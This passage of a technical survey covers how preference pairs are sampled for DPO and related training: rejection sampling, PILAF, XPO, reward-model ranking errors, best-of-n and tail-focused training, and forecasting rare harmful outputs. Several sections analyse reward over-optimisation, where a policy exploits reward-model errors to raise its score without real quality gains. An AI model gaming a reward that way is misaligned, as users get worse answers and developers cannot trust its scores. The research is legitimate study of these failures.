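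Suppose that β = 1, the reference model has written four candidates, and the method repeatedly picks one at random and accepts or rejects it.

| Candidate | Reward | Acceptance probability | Chance of being the first accepted | Acceptance probability after A is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.00 | 56% | – |
| B | 2.5 | 0.61 | 34% | 1.00 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.14 | 8% | 0.22 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.08 |

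Each accepted response leaves the pool, and the method recalculates r_max. If A is accepted first, B becomes the best remaining candidate and is always accepted when drawn. The first two accepted responses are A and B, in either order, 71% of the time.

A smaller β means trusting the reward model more. A is the first candidate accepted 92% of the time at β = 0.2, but only 32% of the time at β = 5, which is close to the 25% of a random pick. As β approaches zero, the method takes the highest-scoring candidates, which is what most developers mean by "rejection sampling". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as fine-tuning on the responses that a reward model scores highest, and calls it one of the most widely used but least documented methods in the field.

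The proof that the accepted responses follow π_opt assumes an unlimited number of candidates, whereas Liu and colleagues used 64. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reward under π_opt is σ²/β above the reference model's average. The best of 64 candidates is about 2.3σ above the reference average. When β is below about 0.43σ, the average reward under π_opt is therefore higher than the best candidate is likely to score, and the method can do little more than return the top few candidates.

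### What rejection sampling gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue from HH-RLHF. Their policy had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, compared each candidate with a randomly chosen response from the supervised model, and the log-odds of winning was the candidate's reward. They reduced 64 candidates per prompt to eight at β = 0.5, paired them off, and used the same reward model to label the pairs.

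The table shows results after DPO. The first two result columns give the percentage of comparisons in which a large language model preferred the policy's output to the reference text. For the last two, human raters saw outputs from all three policies and chose the best, with ties allowed.

| Training pairs | Summaries, AI judge | Dialogue, AI judge | Summaries, raters | Dialogue, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
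| Original human-labelled pairs | 67.7 | 24.0 | 21 | 15 |
| Ordinary samples from the supervised model | 69.0 | 39.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Samples accepted by the method | 71.9 | 41.0 | 48 | 31 |

Accepted samples did best in both kinds of evaluation. The results differed for ordinary samples on the summary task, where raters chose the policy trained on them less often than the one trained on the original pairs. On dialogue, nearly all of the improvement measured by the AI judge came from replacing the original pairs with fresh samples, and the tilt added only 1.4 points. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the tilt added 3.5 points on dialogue and 0.4 on summaries.

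Much of the benefit may come from including better responses. When the researchers put all 64 ordinary samples through a knockout tournament and trained on every match, the policy won 71.1% of its summary comparisons, close to the 71.9% for eight accepted samples. Pairing the 64 at random gave 68.8%. Of the four values of β they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate, beating 0, which keeps only the top scorers. However, the judge in that test was the reward model that had selected and labelled the data.

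The method also tends to produce pairs with similar rewards. In the example, a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer A to B only 62% of the time. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO gained little from the pairs of good responses that double Thompson sampling selected. Liu and colleagues' pairs probably had wider gaps, because they came from eight accepted responses rather than the first two. A developer who pays for human labels and accepts only two responses per prompt could run into the problem more easily.

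### Sampling either side of the current policy

Rejection sampling needs a reward model before it can start. PILAF, the sampler designed by Feng and colleagues, instead uses the reward implied by the policy itself, r_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref). Half of its pairs are two ordinary responses from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from each of two altered versions of the policy:

π₊ ∝ π_θ · exp(r_θ) and π₋ ∝ π_θ · exp(−r_θ).

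The first exaggerates whatever training has changed so far, and the second partly undoes it. Substituting the formula for r_θ gives π₊ ∝ π_θ^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β) and π₋ ∝ π_θ^(1−β) · π_ref^β. In practice, the sampler applies these formulas one token at a time. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. If h_θ and h_ref are the logits from the policy and the reference model, the altered versions use

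(1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref and (1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref.

For example, suppose there are three possible next tokens and β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments.

| Token | Reference model | Current policy | Pushed further (π₊) | Pulled back (π₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.624 | 0.574 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.308 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.118 |

Log-probabilities can serve as logits. For the first token under π₊, the new logit is 1.1 × log 0.60 − 0.1 × log 0.30 = −0.44. Its exponential is 0.64, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all three tokens, 1.03, gives a probability of 0.624. The changes in probability at one token are small, but they can add up over a response of several hundred tokens.

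Suppose training has taught a policy to advise users to check its answers, even ones that don't need it. The pushed version does this more often and the pulled version less often, so a labeller who compares their responses can show whether the policy does it too much. But neither version is likely to give a good answer that both the policy and the reference model almost never produce.

In the first round of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling and can only help once training has changed the policy.

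### Why the tilt corrects the gradient

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF to make the DPO loss push the policy in the direction that most improves the true objective, J, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. For two responses to a prompt, let Δ* be the true reward gap and Δ the gap implied by the policy. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two implied rewards. If both responses come from the current policy, the pair's contribution to improving J is proportional to

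(Δ* − Δ) · g,

while its average contribution to reducing the DPO loss is proportional to

(σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ)) · g.

When Δ is close to Δ*, the difference between the sigmoids is roughly σ′(Δ)·(Δ* − Δ), where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope. DPO therefore multiplies each pair's contribution by an unwanted factor of σ′(Δ), which is the p(1 − p) from the earlier calculation of a label's information. Relative to a tie, a pair with an implied gap of 4 counts for about a fourteenth as much as it should.

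The developer can cancel this factor by sampling each pair with a frequency proportional to 1/σ′(Δ), which equals

2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs of ordinary responses, and the two exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from π₊ and one from π₋, in either order. Mixing the two kinds of pair in the right proportion therefore gives every pair the required frequency.

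The theorem states that the gradient of the loss is then −(β/Z)·∇J plus an error, where Z is a positive constant. It assumes Bradley–Terry labels, a suitable weight for each prompt and an average over unlimited data. It also assumes that true and implied rewards lie between −R and R and that the gradient of the implied reward is no longer than G. The error is at most

0.1 · (1 + e^(2R)) · G/Z

times the mean squared difference between Δ* and Δ. At R = 5, the factor 0.1·(1 + e^(2R)) is about 2,200. The bound is therefore useful only if the policy's implied rewards are already close to the true ones, which is least likely early in training.

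PILAF also departs from the theorem by drawing exactly half of its pairs from π₊ and π₋. In theory, the correct share depends on the sums that normalise π₊ and π₋, which take too much computation, so Feng and colleagues replace both with 1. The product of the true sums is at least 1, so the correct share is at least half. If the implied rewards of the policy's responses were normally distributed, the correct share would be 73% with a standard deviation of 1 and 98% with a standard deviation of 2. PILAF may therefore use too few tilted pairs to cancel the factor completely.

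A second result concerns noise from a finite dataset. If the policy can represent the true reward exactly, the shortfall in J shrinks in proportion to d/n once n is large enough, where d is the number of parameters and n here is the number of labelled pairs. The experiments had billions of parameters and 161,000 prompts, so they were far from meeting the conditions for this result.

### PILAF in experiments

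Feng and colleagues tested PILAF in the same experiments as the selection method described earlier, using a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model again labelled the pairs and also scored the trained policies. The iterative version collects labels once per round, and the online version collects them at every training step. The table adds PILAF to the two samplers already compared. Generation compute is measured in passes, where one pass means running one model through one complete response.

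| Sampler | Passes per pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | 2 | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest of eight | 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | 3 | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

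PILAF achieved the best objective value in both versions. In the iterative test, it reached the other samplers' final reward about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues say saves around 40% of the labels and computation.

Most of the reward-tilted sampler's advantage over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference model. Lower KL divergence accounts for 1.02 of the 1.38-point improvement in the iterative test and 0.61 of the 0.69-point improvement in the online test. The size of this contribution depends on β. Reward alone improved by 0.36 and 0.08 points, respectively. The published results give no error ranges, so the online gain in reward could easily be noise.

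PILAF may be more useful for repairing a flawed policy. In another online test, Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset of other models' responses. With ordinary sampling, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose quickly while its reward improved less and less. With PILAF, KL divergence fluctuated at first, but the policy ended with higher reward and much lower KL divergence than under ordinary sampling.

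PILAF averages three passes per pair because every tilted response requires running both models, so an ordinary pair takes two passes and a tilted pair takes four. At the earlier prices for short responses, PILAF saves only $0.002 per pair over best-of-eight, which is negligible next to the cost of a human label. The developer also needs both models' logits at every token, which many commercial services don't provide.

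These tests used a simulated labeller that followed the Bradley–Terry model, as the theorem assumes, and relied on the same reward model that scored the results. People may be less consistent, and a policy that scores well on one reward model won't necessarily suit them.

### A stronger tilt

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) had already derived nearly the same mixture in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, while studying how quickly DPO converges. They studied a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, trained with exact gradients. They measured error as the largest difference between a true reward gap and the policy's implied gap.

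When pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. With the paper's mixture, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). The bounds are similar after one step, but after five they are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. The mixture converges faster because it cancels the same sigmoid slope that PILAF does. With noisy gradients, the paper guarantees only that, under its conditions, the error falls to a level proportional to the noise.

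For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs from the current policy and the rest from

π_θ^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and π_θ^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2).

These are PILAF's formulas with ½ in place of β, so at β = 0.1 the tilt is five times as strong. In the three-token example, the first token would have a probability of 0.71 in the pushed version and 0.46 in the pulled one, compared with 0.62 and 0.57 under PILAF. The developer must also choose a typical reward gap, which sets the ratio of ordinary to tilted pairs. Feng and colleagues present the lack of such settings as an advantage of PILAF, but they did not include this stronger version in their comparison.

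Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on each of two prompt sets, repeating the later rounds with three random seeds. The table shows how often, on test prompts, a reward model preferred the final policy's responses to the reference model's.

| Source of each pair | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
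| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline improvements of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points are relative to the first row, and most of each came simply from sampling from the current policy. The mixture beat ordinary on-policy sampling by 2.4 and 0.9 points. The second gain is smaller than the mixture's standard deviation across seeds (1.7 points).

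The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results here too. The loss also used the reward model's estimated probability that each response would win, which contains more information than a human choice would. A person comparing two similar responses usually just picks one, and the extra noise could hide an advantage this small.

Their analysis also treats choosing the best and worst of several responses as a kind of tilted sampling that uses an external reward instead of the policy's implied one. The usual rule of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses therefore approximates the tilted half of their mixture and omits the ordinary pairs. The tilted half alone oversamples pairs with wide reward gaps, so adding some ordinary pairs to a max–min dataset might help, though their experiments did not test this.

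### One response from the reference model

All of these samplers depend on the current policy or the reference model producing good responses reasonably often. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show how badly ordinary online DPO can do when this fails. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With one pair labelled per round, there is a fixed chance that every policy remains well short of the best objective for

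½ · exp( 1/(8β) )

rounds. At β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds. Sampling from the current policy doesn't help, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and seldom tries the better response.

XPO draws one response from the current policy π and the other from the reference model, and adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The bonus is a term α·log π(y) for each response y drawn from the reference model, where α sets its strength. Because training minimises the loss, this term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model and leaves more probability for unusual ones. If an unusual response turns out to be poor, later labels can correct the policy.

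XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the policies under consideration, rather than on how well the reference model covers them. If only two responses are possible, sampling each half the time gives a coverage value C of at most 2, even if the reference model produces the better one once in a million draws. The guarantee assumes that training can reach the optimal policy and that no policy's log-ratio to the reference model is too large. It also assumes that the developer can find the policy that minimises the modified loss, which may be hard when β is small.

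Xie and colleagues tested the bonus in three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against an otherwise identical run without it. The test therefore does not measure whether drawing a response from the reference model helps. The final length-controlled win rate was 29.4% with the bonus and 27.3% without, and the Arena-Hard scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Accuracy on school mathematics was 76.0% with the bonus and 72.9% without. Xie and colleagues warn that chat win rates can change by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than either chat gain.

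Another model trained from the same starting point used the best and worst of eight responses for each pair, which took four times as much generation. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than XPO's, at 31.7%, but its Arena-Hard score was lower, at 23.1. Given these mixed results, exploration may be a low-compute substitute for more candidates, but one run of each is not enough to establish this.

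Feng and colleagues tested XPO's sampling and modified loss. In the iterative version, XPO came second to PILAF with an objective of −12.80 because it had the lowest KL divergence of any method, although it also had the lowest reward. In the online version, it came last. Its published objective is −8.96, but the published reward of −6.42 and KL divergence of 16.46 work out to −8.07 at β = 0.1. Both figures are below the −7.11 for two ordinary samples.

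One possible reason is that the reference model becomes too easy to beat. As the policy improves, a labeller can predict the winner of most such comparisons, so each label provides less information. Shi and colleagues' results on Iterative-Prompt fit this explanation. After two rounds, pairing the policy with the reference model gave a win rate of 80.3%, compared with 77.5% for two samples from the policy, but after three rounds the pairing with the reference model had the lower win rate. On Safe-RLHF, however, that pairing went from slightly behind to slightly ahead. A developer who uses reference-model responses could track how often they win and switch to another sampler once they rarely do.

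## Which responses matter after deployment

Which responses a developer can safely leave out of the data depends on what happens after deployment. Users mostly see typical responses, so these determine the model's everyday quality. The high-reward tail, the small share of the starting model's responses that are best, matters because training moves the policy towards it. Rare failures matter because a model with many users will produce them regularly, even if they are too rare to show up in the training data.

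### Where training puts the probability

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the high-reward tail under the simplifying assumption that the true rewards of the starting model's responses to a prompt are uniform between 0 and 1. Any reward without ties can be put on this scale by replacing each response's raw reward with u, the fraction of the starting model's responses that score lower. A tenth of the responses then lie above 0.9 and half lie below 0.5.

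KL-penalised training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). The share of the trained policy's responses that come from between positions a and b is therefore

( e^(b/β) − e^(a/β) ) / ( e^(1/β) − 1 ).

At β = 0.2, the top tenth of responses gets (148.4 − 90.0)/147.4, or 40%, of the probability, and the bottom half gets 8%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β. The win rate is the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the starting model.

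| β | Share from the top tenth | Share from the bottom half | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 38% | 58% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 8% | 81% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.7% | 90% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.005% | 95% | 2.0 |

After training at β = 0.2, the policy's median response would have ranked at the 86th percentile for quality among the starting model's responses. Preference data about the starting model's average answers therefore becomes less and less informative about what users will see.

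The uniform scale probably understates this shift. With that scale and β = 0.2, training makes no response more than about five times as likely as before. If rewards are normally distributed and training uses them directly, a policy with the same KL divergence makes a response whose reward is three standard deviations above the mean 16 times as likely.

### How much ranking errors cost

Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens if the reward model puts some responses in the wrong order. Let f turn a response's true reward into the reward model's score. They assume that the scores are also uniform, so the KL divergence is the same for every f. The win rate becomes

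∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) ),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response that scores u. Mistakes at high scores cost more because the weight e^(u/β) is larger there.

The table applies this formula to reward models that rank part of the range in reverse order. The columns show win rates for increasingly strong training.

| Ranking by the reward model | KL 0.04 | KL 0.65 | KL 2.0 | KL 2.9 |
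|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 58% | 81% | 95% | 98% |
| Top tenth reversed | 58% | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Top half reversed | 56% | 63% | 55% | 52% |
| Top 40% correct, the rest reversed | 55% | 77% | 95% | 98% |
| Top tenth correct, the rest reversed | 47% | 49% | 84% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best responses, and that ranking only the top responses correctly is nearly enough. The third row has the familiar rise and fall, and the fourth stays close to the ideal. However, a reward model that is right about only the top tenth helps only when training is strong. At a KL divergence of 0.65, it leaves the policy no better than before. If only the top tenth is reversed, the win rate can't fall below 90% however strong the training, so the errors that ruin a policy have to extend well below the very best responses.

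The model gives the same score to all responses with the same true reward, so it leaves out random errors, which do more damage as selection gets stronger. Comparisons between good responses therefore become more valuable as the planned training gets stronger, but a reward model for light training also needs to be accurate on ordinary responses.

### Finding responses good enough to compare

Good responses are hard to collect from the policy itself. Finding two responses in the policy's top 1% takes 200 samples per prompt on average and requires a scorer that can recognise them. A stronger model can easily write responses this good, but Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on the stronger model's responses can backfire.

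Their test used 5,000 medical questions, with one pair of responses for each, and GPT-4.1 chose the better response. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the pairs and compared it with Qwen3-8B, the finished reasoning model of the same size. When the pairs came from the base model itself, the trained model won 26.8% of comparisons and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark based on experts' criteria. When the pairs came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 22.4% and scored 0.280. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was 0.303, about the same as with the base model's pairs alone.

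Zhang and colleagues think the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers, which can raise a judge's rating without making an answer more useful. Poor coverage may be a simpler explanation for the worst result, because the reward model trained only on Gemini's responses had no weak answers in its training data, while the policy's early answers were almost all weak. Zhang and colleagues also note that other developers have trained good reward models on other models' responses, using far more data (up to 20 million samples).

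Their alternative uses the strong responses to write a rubric for each prompt. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a response's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. GPT-4.1 writes a first draft from the prompt alone, then revises it to distinguish between two strong responses. This revision can be repeated, each time using the two candidates that score highest under the current rubric.

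One prompt described a patient with a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two Gemini answers each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric because both gave the right diagnosis and called it an emergency. The revised rubric added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned such imaging, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The next table shows the results of reinforcement learning with these rubrics. Win rates against Qwen3-8B are in percent, and the finance score comes from PRBench, another benchmark that uses experts' criteria.

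| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Finance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 10.8 | 0.172 | 5.8 | 0.174 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 35.9 | 25.8 | 0.300 | 26.0 | 0.222 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.5 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
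| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
| Revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 | 0.296 |
| Revised with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

Pairs from the stronger Gemini model gave better rubrics than pairs from the weaker one, and four pairs did better than one. There is less evidence that a varied pool helps. The one-point gain on general prompts could be noise, since a 40% win rate on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with rubrics from four varied pairs kept their gains for much longer.

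With one pair per prompt, the rubric from Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and the reward model trained on the policy's own responses gave almost the same health win rate, though the rubric had the higher HealthBench score. The larger gains came with four pairs per prompt, so these results don't show that rubrics make better use of each comparison than a reward model does. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models wouldn't affect the comparison.

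Even the best rubrics had trouble choosing between two good answers. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% with one revised using four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures can be below 50% because ties counted as errors. On pairs from the weaker starting model, agreement rose from 66.2% to 68.9%.

### When a few scores are enormous

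A rubric's score can't exceed 1, but most reward models have no upper limit, so a few responses could get enormous scores by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when the KL penalty fails to contain such mistakes. It treats a response's score as its true quality plus an error, and the result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

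For example, let the chance of an error above t be 1/t³. A policy could raise the total probability of those responses to 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average score rises by at least about 10, because it gains t or more on a share 10/t of its responses. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · log(10t²).

The KL divergence is about 0.16 for t = 1,000 and about 0.003 for t = 100,000. With a large enough t, the policy can get the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence, while users get no improvement in quality. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues allows a gain of only about 0.6 at a KL divergence of 0.16, and less than 0.1 at 0.003.

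The outcome is much better if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality also has a light tail but no upper limit, the policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores but found little to exploit. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

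Light tails don't explain why over-optimisation still happens. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of average quality, and all other responses are scored perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors, so even the strictest selection gives responses no more than about one unit better than average. Yano and colleagues describe a similar problem in their analysis of wrong answers with widely spread scores.

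A developer can have people compare some of the policy responses that the reward model scores highest with ordinary ones. If people no longer prefer the highest-scoring responses, more training on that reward model will probably make the policy worse.

### Systems that keep the best of several responses

Some systems use best-of-n selection to answer each prompt. With an accurate scorer, the chance that the best of n responses is in the model's top tenth is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one response, 34% for four and 81% for 16. The best of 16 is worse than the model's median response only once in 65,536 prompts on average, so the quality of the bottom half of responses hardly matters.

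A policy with a lower average can be the better choice when only the best of several responses is used. For example, if one policy always produces answers worth 0.6, and another produces answers worth 0.4 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the rest of the time, the second averages only 0.46. But the best of 16 answers from the second policy averages 0.89, compared with 0.6 for the first.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train the policy for the way the system will use it, by maximizing the win rate after selection minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the developer transforms the reward appropriately.

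The method first samples 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference model. A response's calibrated reward, u, is the fraction of those 100 that it outscores. This puts all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, because the reward model's raw scores turned out not to be comparable across prompts. The second step replaces u with e^(10u) for a system that samples four responses and keeps the best. Raising u from 0.9 to 1 then accounts for 63% of the range of rewards, so the policy gains most by improving its best responses.

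The same method can prepare a model for an attacker who tries repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer. The transformed reward here is −e^(−10u), and 63% of its total increase occurs between u = 0 and u = 0.1, so the policy gains most by avoiding its worst responses.

Balashankar and colleagues report best-of-four win rates up to 3% higher than the best existing method's on helpfulness and 8% higher on summaries, and worst-of-four win rates up to 5% higher on harmlessness. A larger model's rewards determined the winners, and that model agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The transformation for best-of-four also beat the existing methods when the system kept the best of two or 32 responses, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact number of responses in advance.

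One hundred samples estimate a position in the tail only roughly. At a true position of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03, and an error that large changes e^(10u) by about a third. The samples need scores but no human labels, and a developer could reuse them as candidates for preference pairs.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a number of samples at all. Their method, TailRL, applies to rewards between 0 and 1. Let p(τ) be the probability that a response's reward exceeds a threshold τ. The average reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, is the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximises

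∫ log p(τ) dτ.

The slope of log p is 1/p, where p is the probability that the policy passes a given reward threshold, so thresholds that it rarely passes get more weight. The series log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k links TailRL to best-of-k. The expected best of k rewards is the integral of 1 − (1 − p)^k over thresholds, so the gradient of TailRL's objective is the sum, over every k, of 1/k times the gradient of the expected best of k.

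The method divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold equally among the sampled responses that pass it. If four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, all four share the credit up to 0.2, the last three share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best response gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. The totals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, so the best response gets 11 times as much credit as the worst, although its reward is only 4.5 times as high. Training then subtracts the average credit from each total.

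Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that maximise average reward. In text mazes, TailRL could learn from starting policies that found the shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts, while the standard methods didn't learn reliably from them. The differences narrowed when the starting policy succeeded more often. In a task that required clicking on the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO did about equally well with one attempt. But with a 3-billion-parameter model, TailRL needed only eight attempts to match RLOO with 1,024, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it needed only four.

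The clearest result came from a task of making programs faster. A correct program's reward was its speed relative to the original, and an incorrect program got zero. Only 2.1% of the starting model's programs were both correct and faster. The policies trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, so more than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just under 1. The TailRL policy made more mistakes, but its average reward was 2.92, and on average the best of its 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original. GRPO and RLOO are meant to maximize average reward, so TailRL's higher average means that part of its advantage came from the other two methods settling on a poor solution.

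A system can test programs and keep the fastest correct one. For open-ended answers, it must rely on a scorer, whose errors limit how many samples are useful. Preference data for such a system should include comparisons between several good responses to the same prompt, because the scorer has to choose among responses like these.

Developers may also not know how people will want to choose among responses. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues from economic theory that training on one fixed set of preferences reduces a model's flexibility when objectives are uncertain or likely to change. Applying preferences after training preserves more flexibility, provided users can apply them well. One way to do this is best-of-n with a scorer chosen for each use, which requires a policy that still produces varied responses.

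### Rare failures at scale

Developers base most training decisions on averages, which reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 responses. A developer who samples five candidates for each of 60,000 prompts gets 300,000 responses and should expect about three harmful answers, with a 5% chance of seeing none. If the deployed model gives 10 million responses a day, about 100 of them will be seriously harmful. A developer who finds no failures in those 300,000 training candidates can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

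Training can make these failures rarer or more common, depending on how the reward model ranks them. In the uniform model with β = 0.2, a response ranked at the bottom becomes about 30 times less likely, which would reduce 100 failures a day to about three. If the reward model mistakenly ranks the failure at the top, it becomes five times as likely, and users get 500 a day. Keeping the best of 16 responses has a stronger effect in both directions. It nearly eliminates a failure that the scorer ranks last and makes one ranked first about 16 times as common.

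Three examples are too few to test which of these will happen. With random pairs, the labeller sees only two of the five candidates for each prompt, so on average about one of the three failures gets a label.

### Forecasting failures before release

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a much smaller test to estimate how often failures will appear in use. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. A prompt that fails once in a million attempts looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still helps to predict how high the probabilities of the worst prompts will be in a larger set.

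The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that such a line should fit the tail of many distributions. Extending it gives the score to expect from the worst of many more prompts.

In a made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The quantity −log p therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 has 1.7%.

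Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model too soon.

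Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the developer can calculate without generating any text. But a model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the worst elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half. The sampling required more than a million responses, although a developer could stop early for prompts that look unlikely to be among the worst.

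The forecasts assume that prompts after deployment resemble those in the test. People who want harmful answers may change their prompts after seeing what fails, and new uses of the model bring new kinds of prompts. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model may receive.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares two ways to estimate very low probabilities directly in small language models. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. Extrapolation estimates the probability from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. In two sets of results, the best importance sampling method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best extrapolation method.

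*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out weaknesses in both importance sampling and extrapolation from activations. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because activations contain more extreme values than the method assumes. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, using a score that measures how close the model is to the event.

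A failure with a probability of 1 in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous steps have been passed. If the developer can draw 1,000 independent samples at each step, the estimate has a standard error of about 23% of its value. Drawing all 6,000 samples directly would give a less than 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. The hard parts are finding a score that rises steadily towards the failure and drawing samples that have already passed the earlier steps.

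### Targeted prompts or more samples

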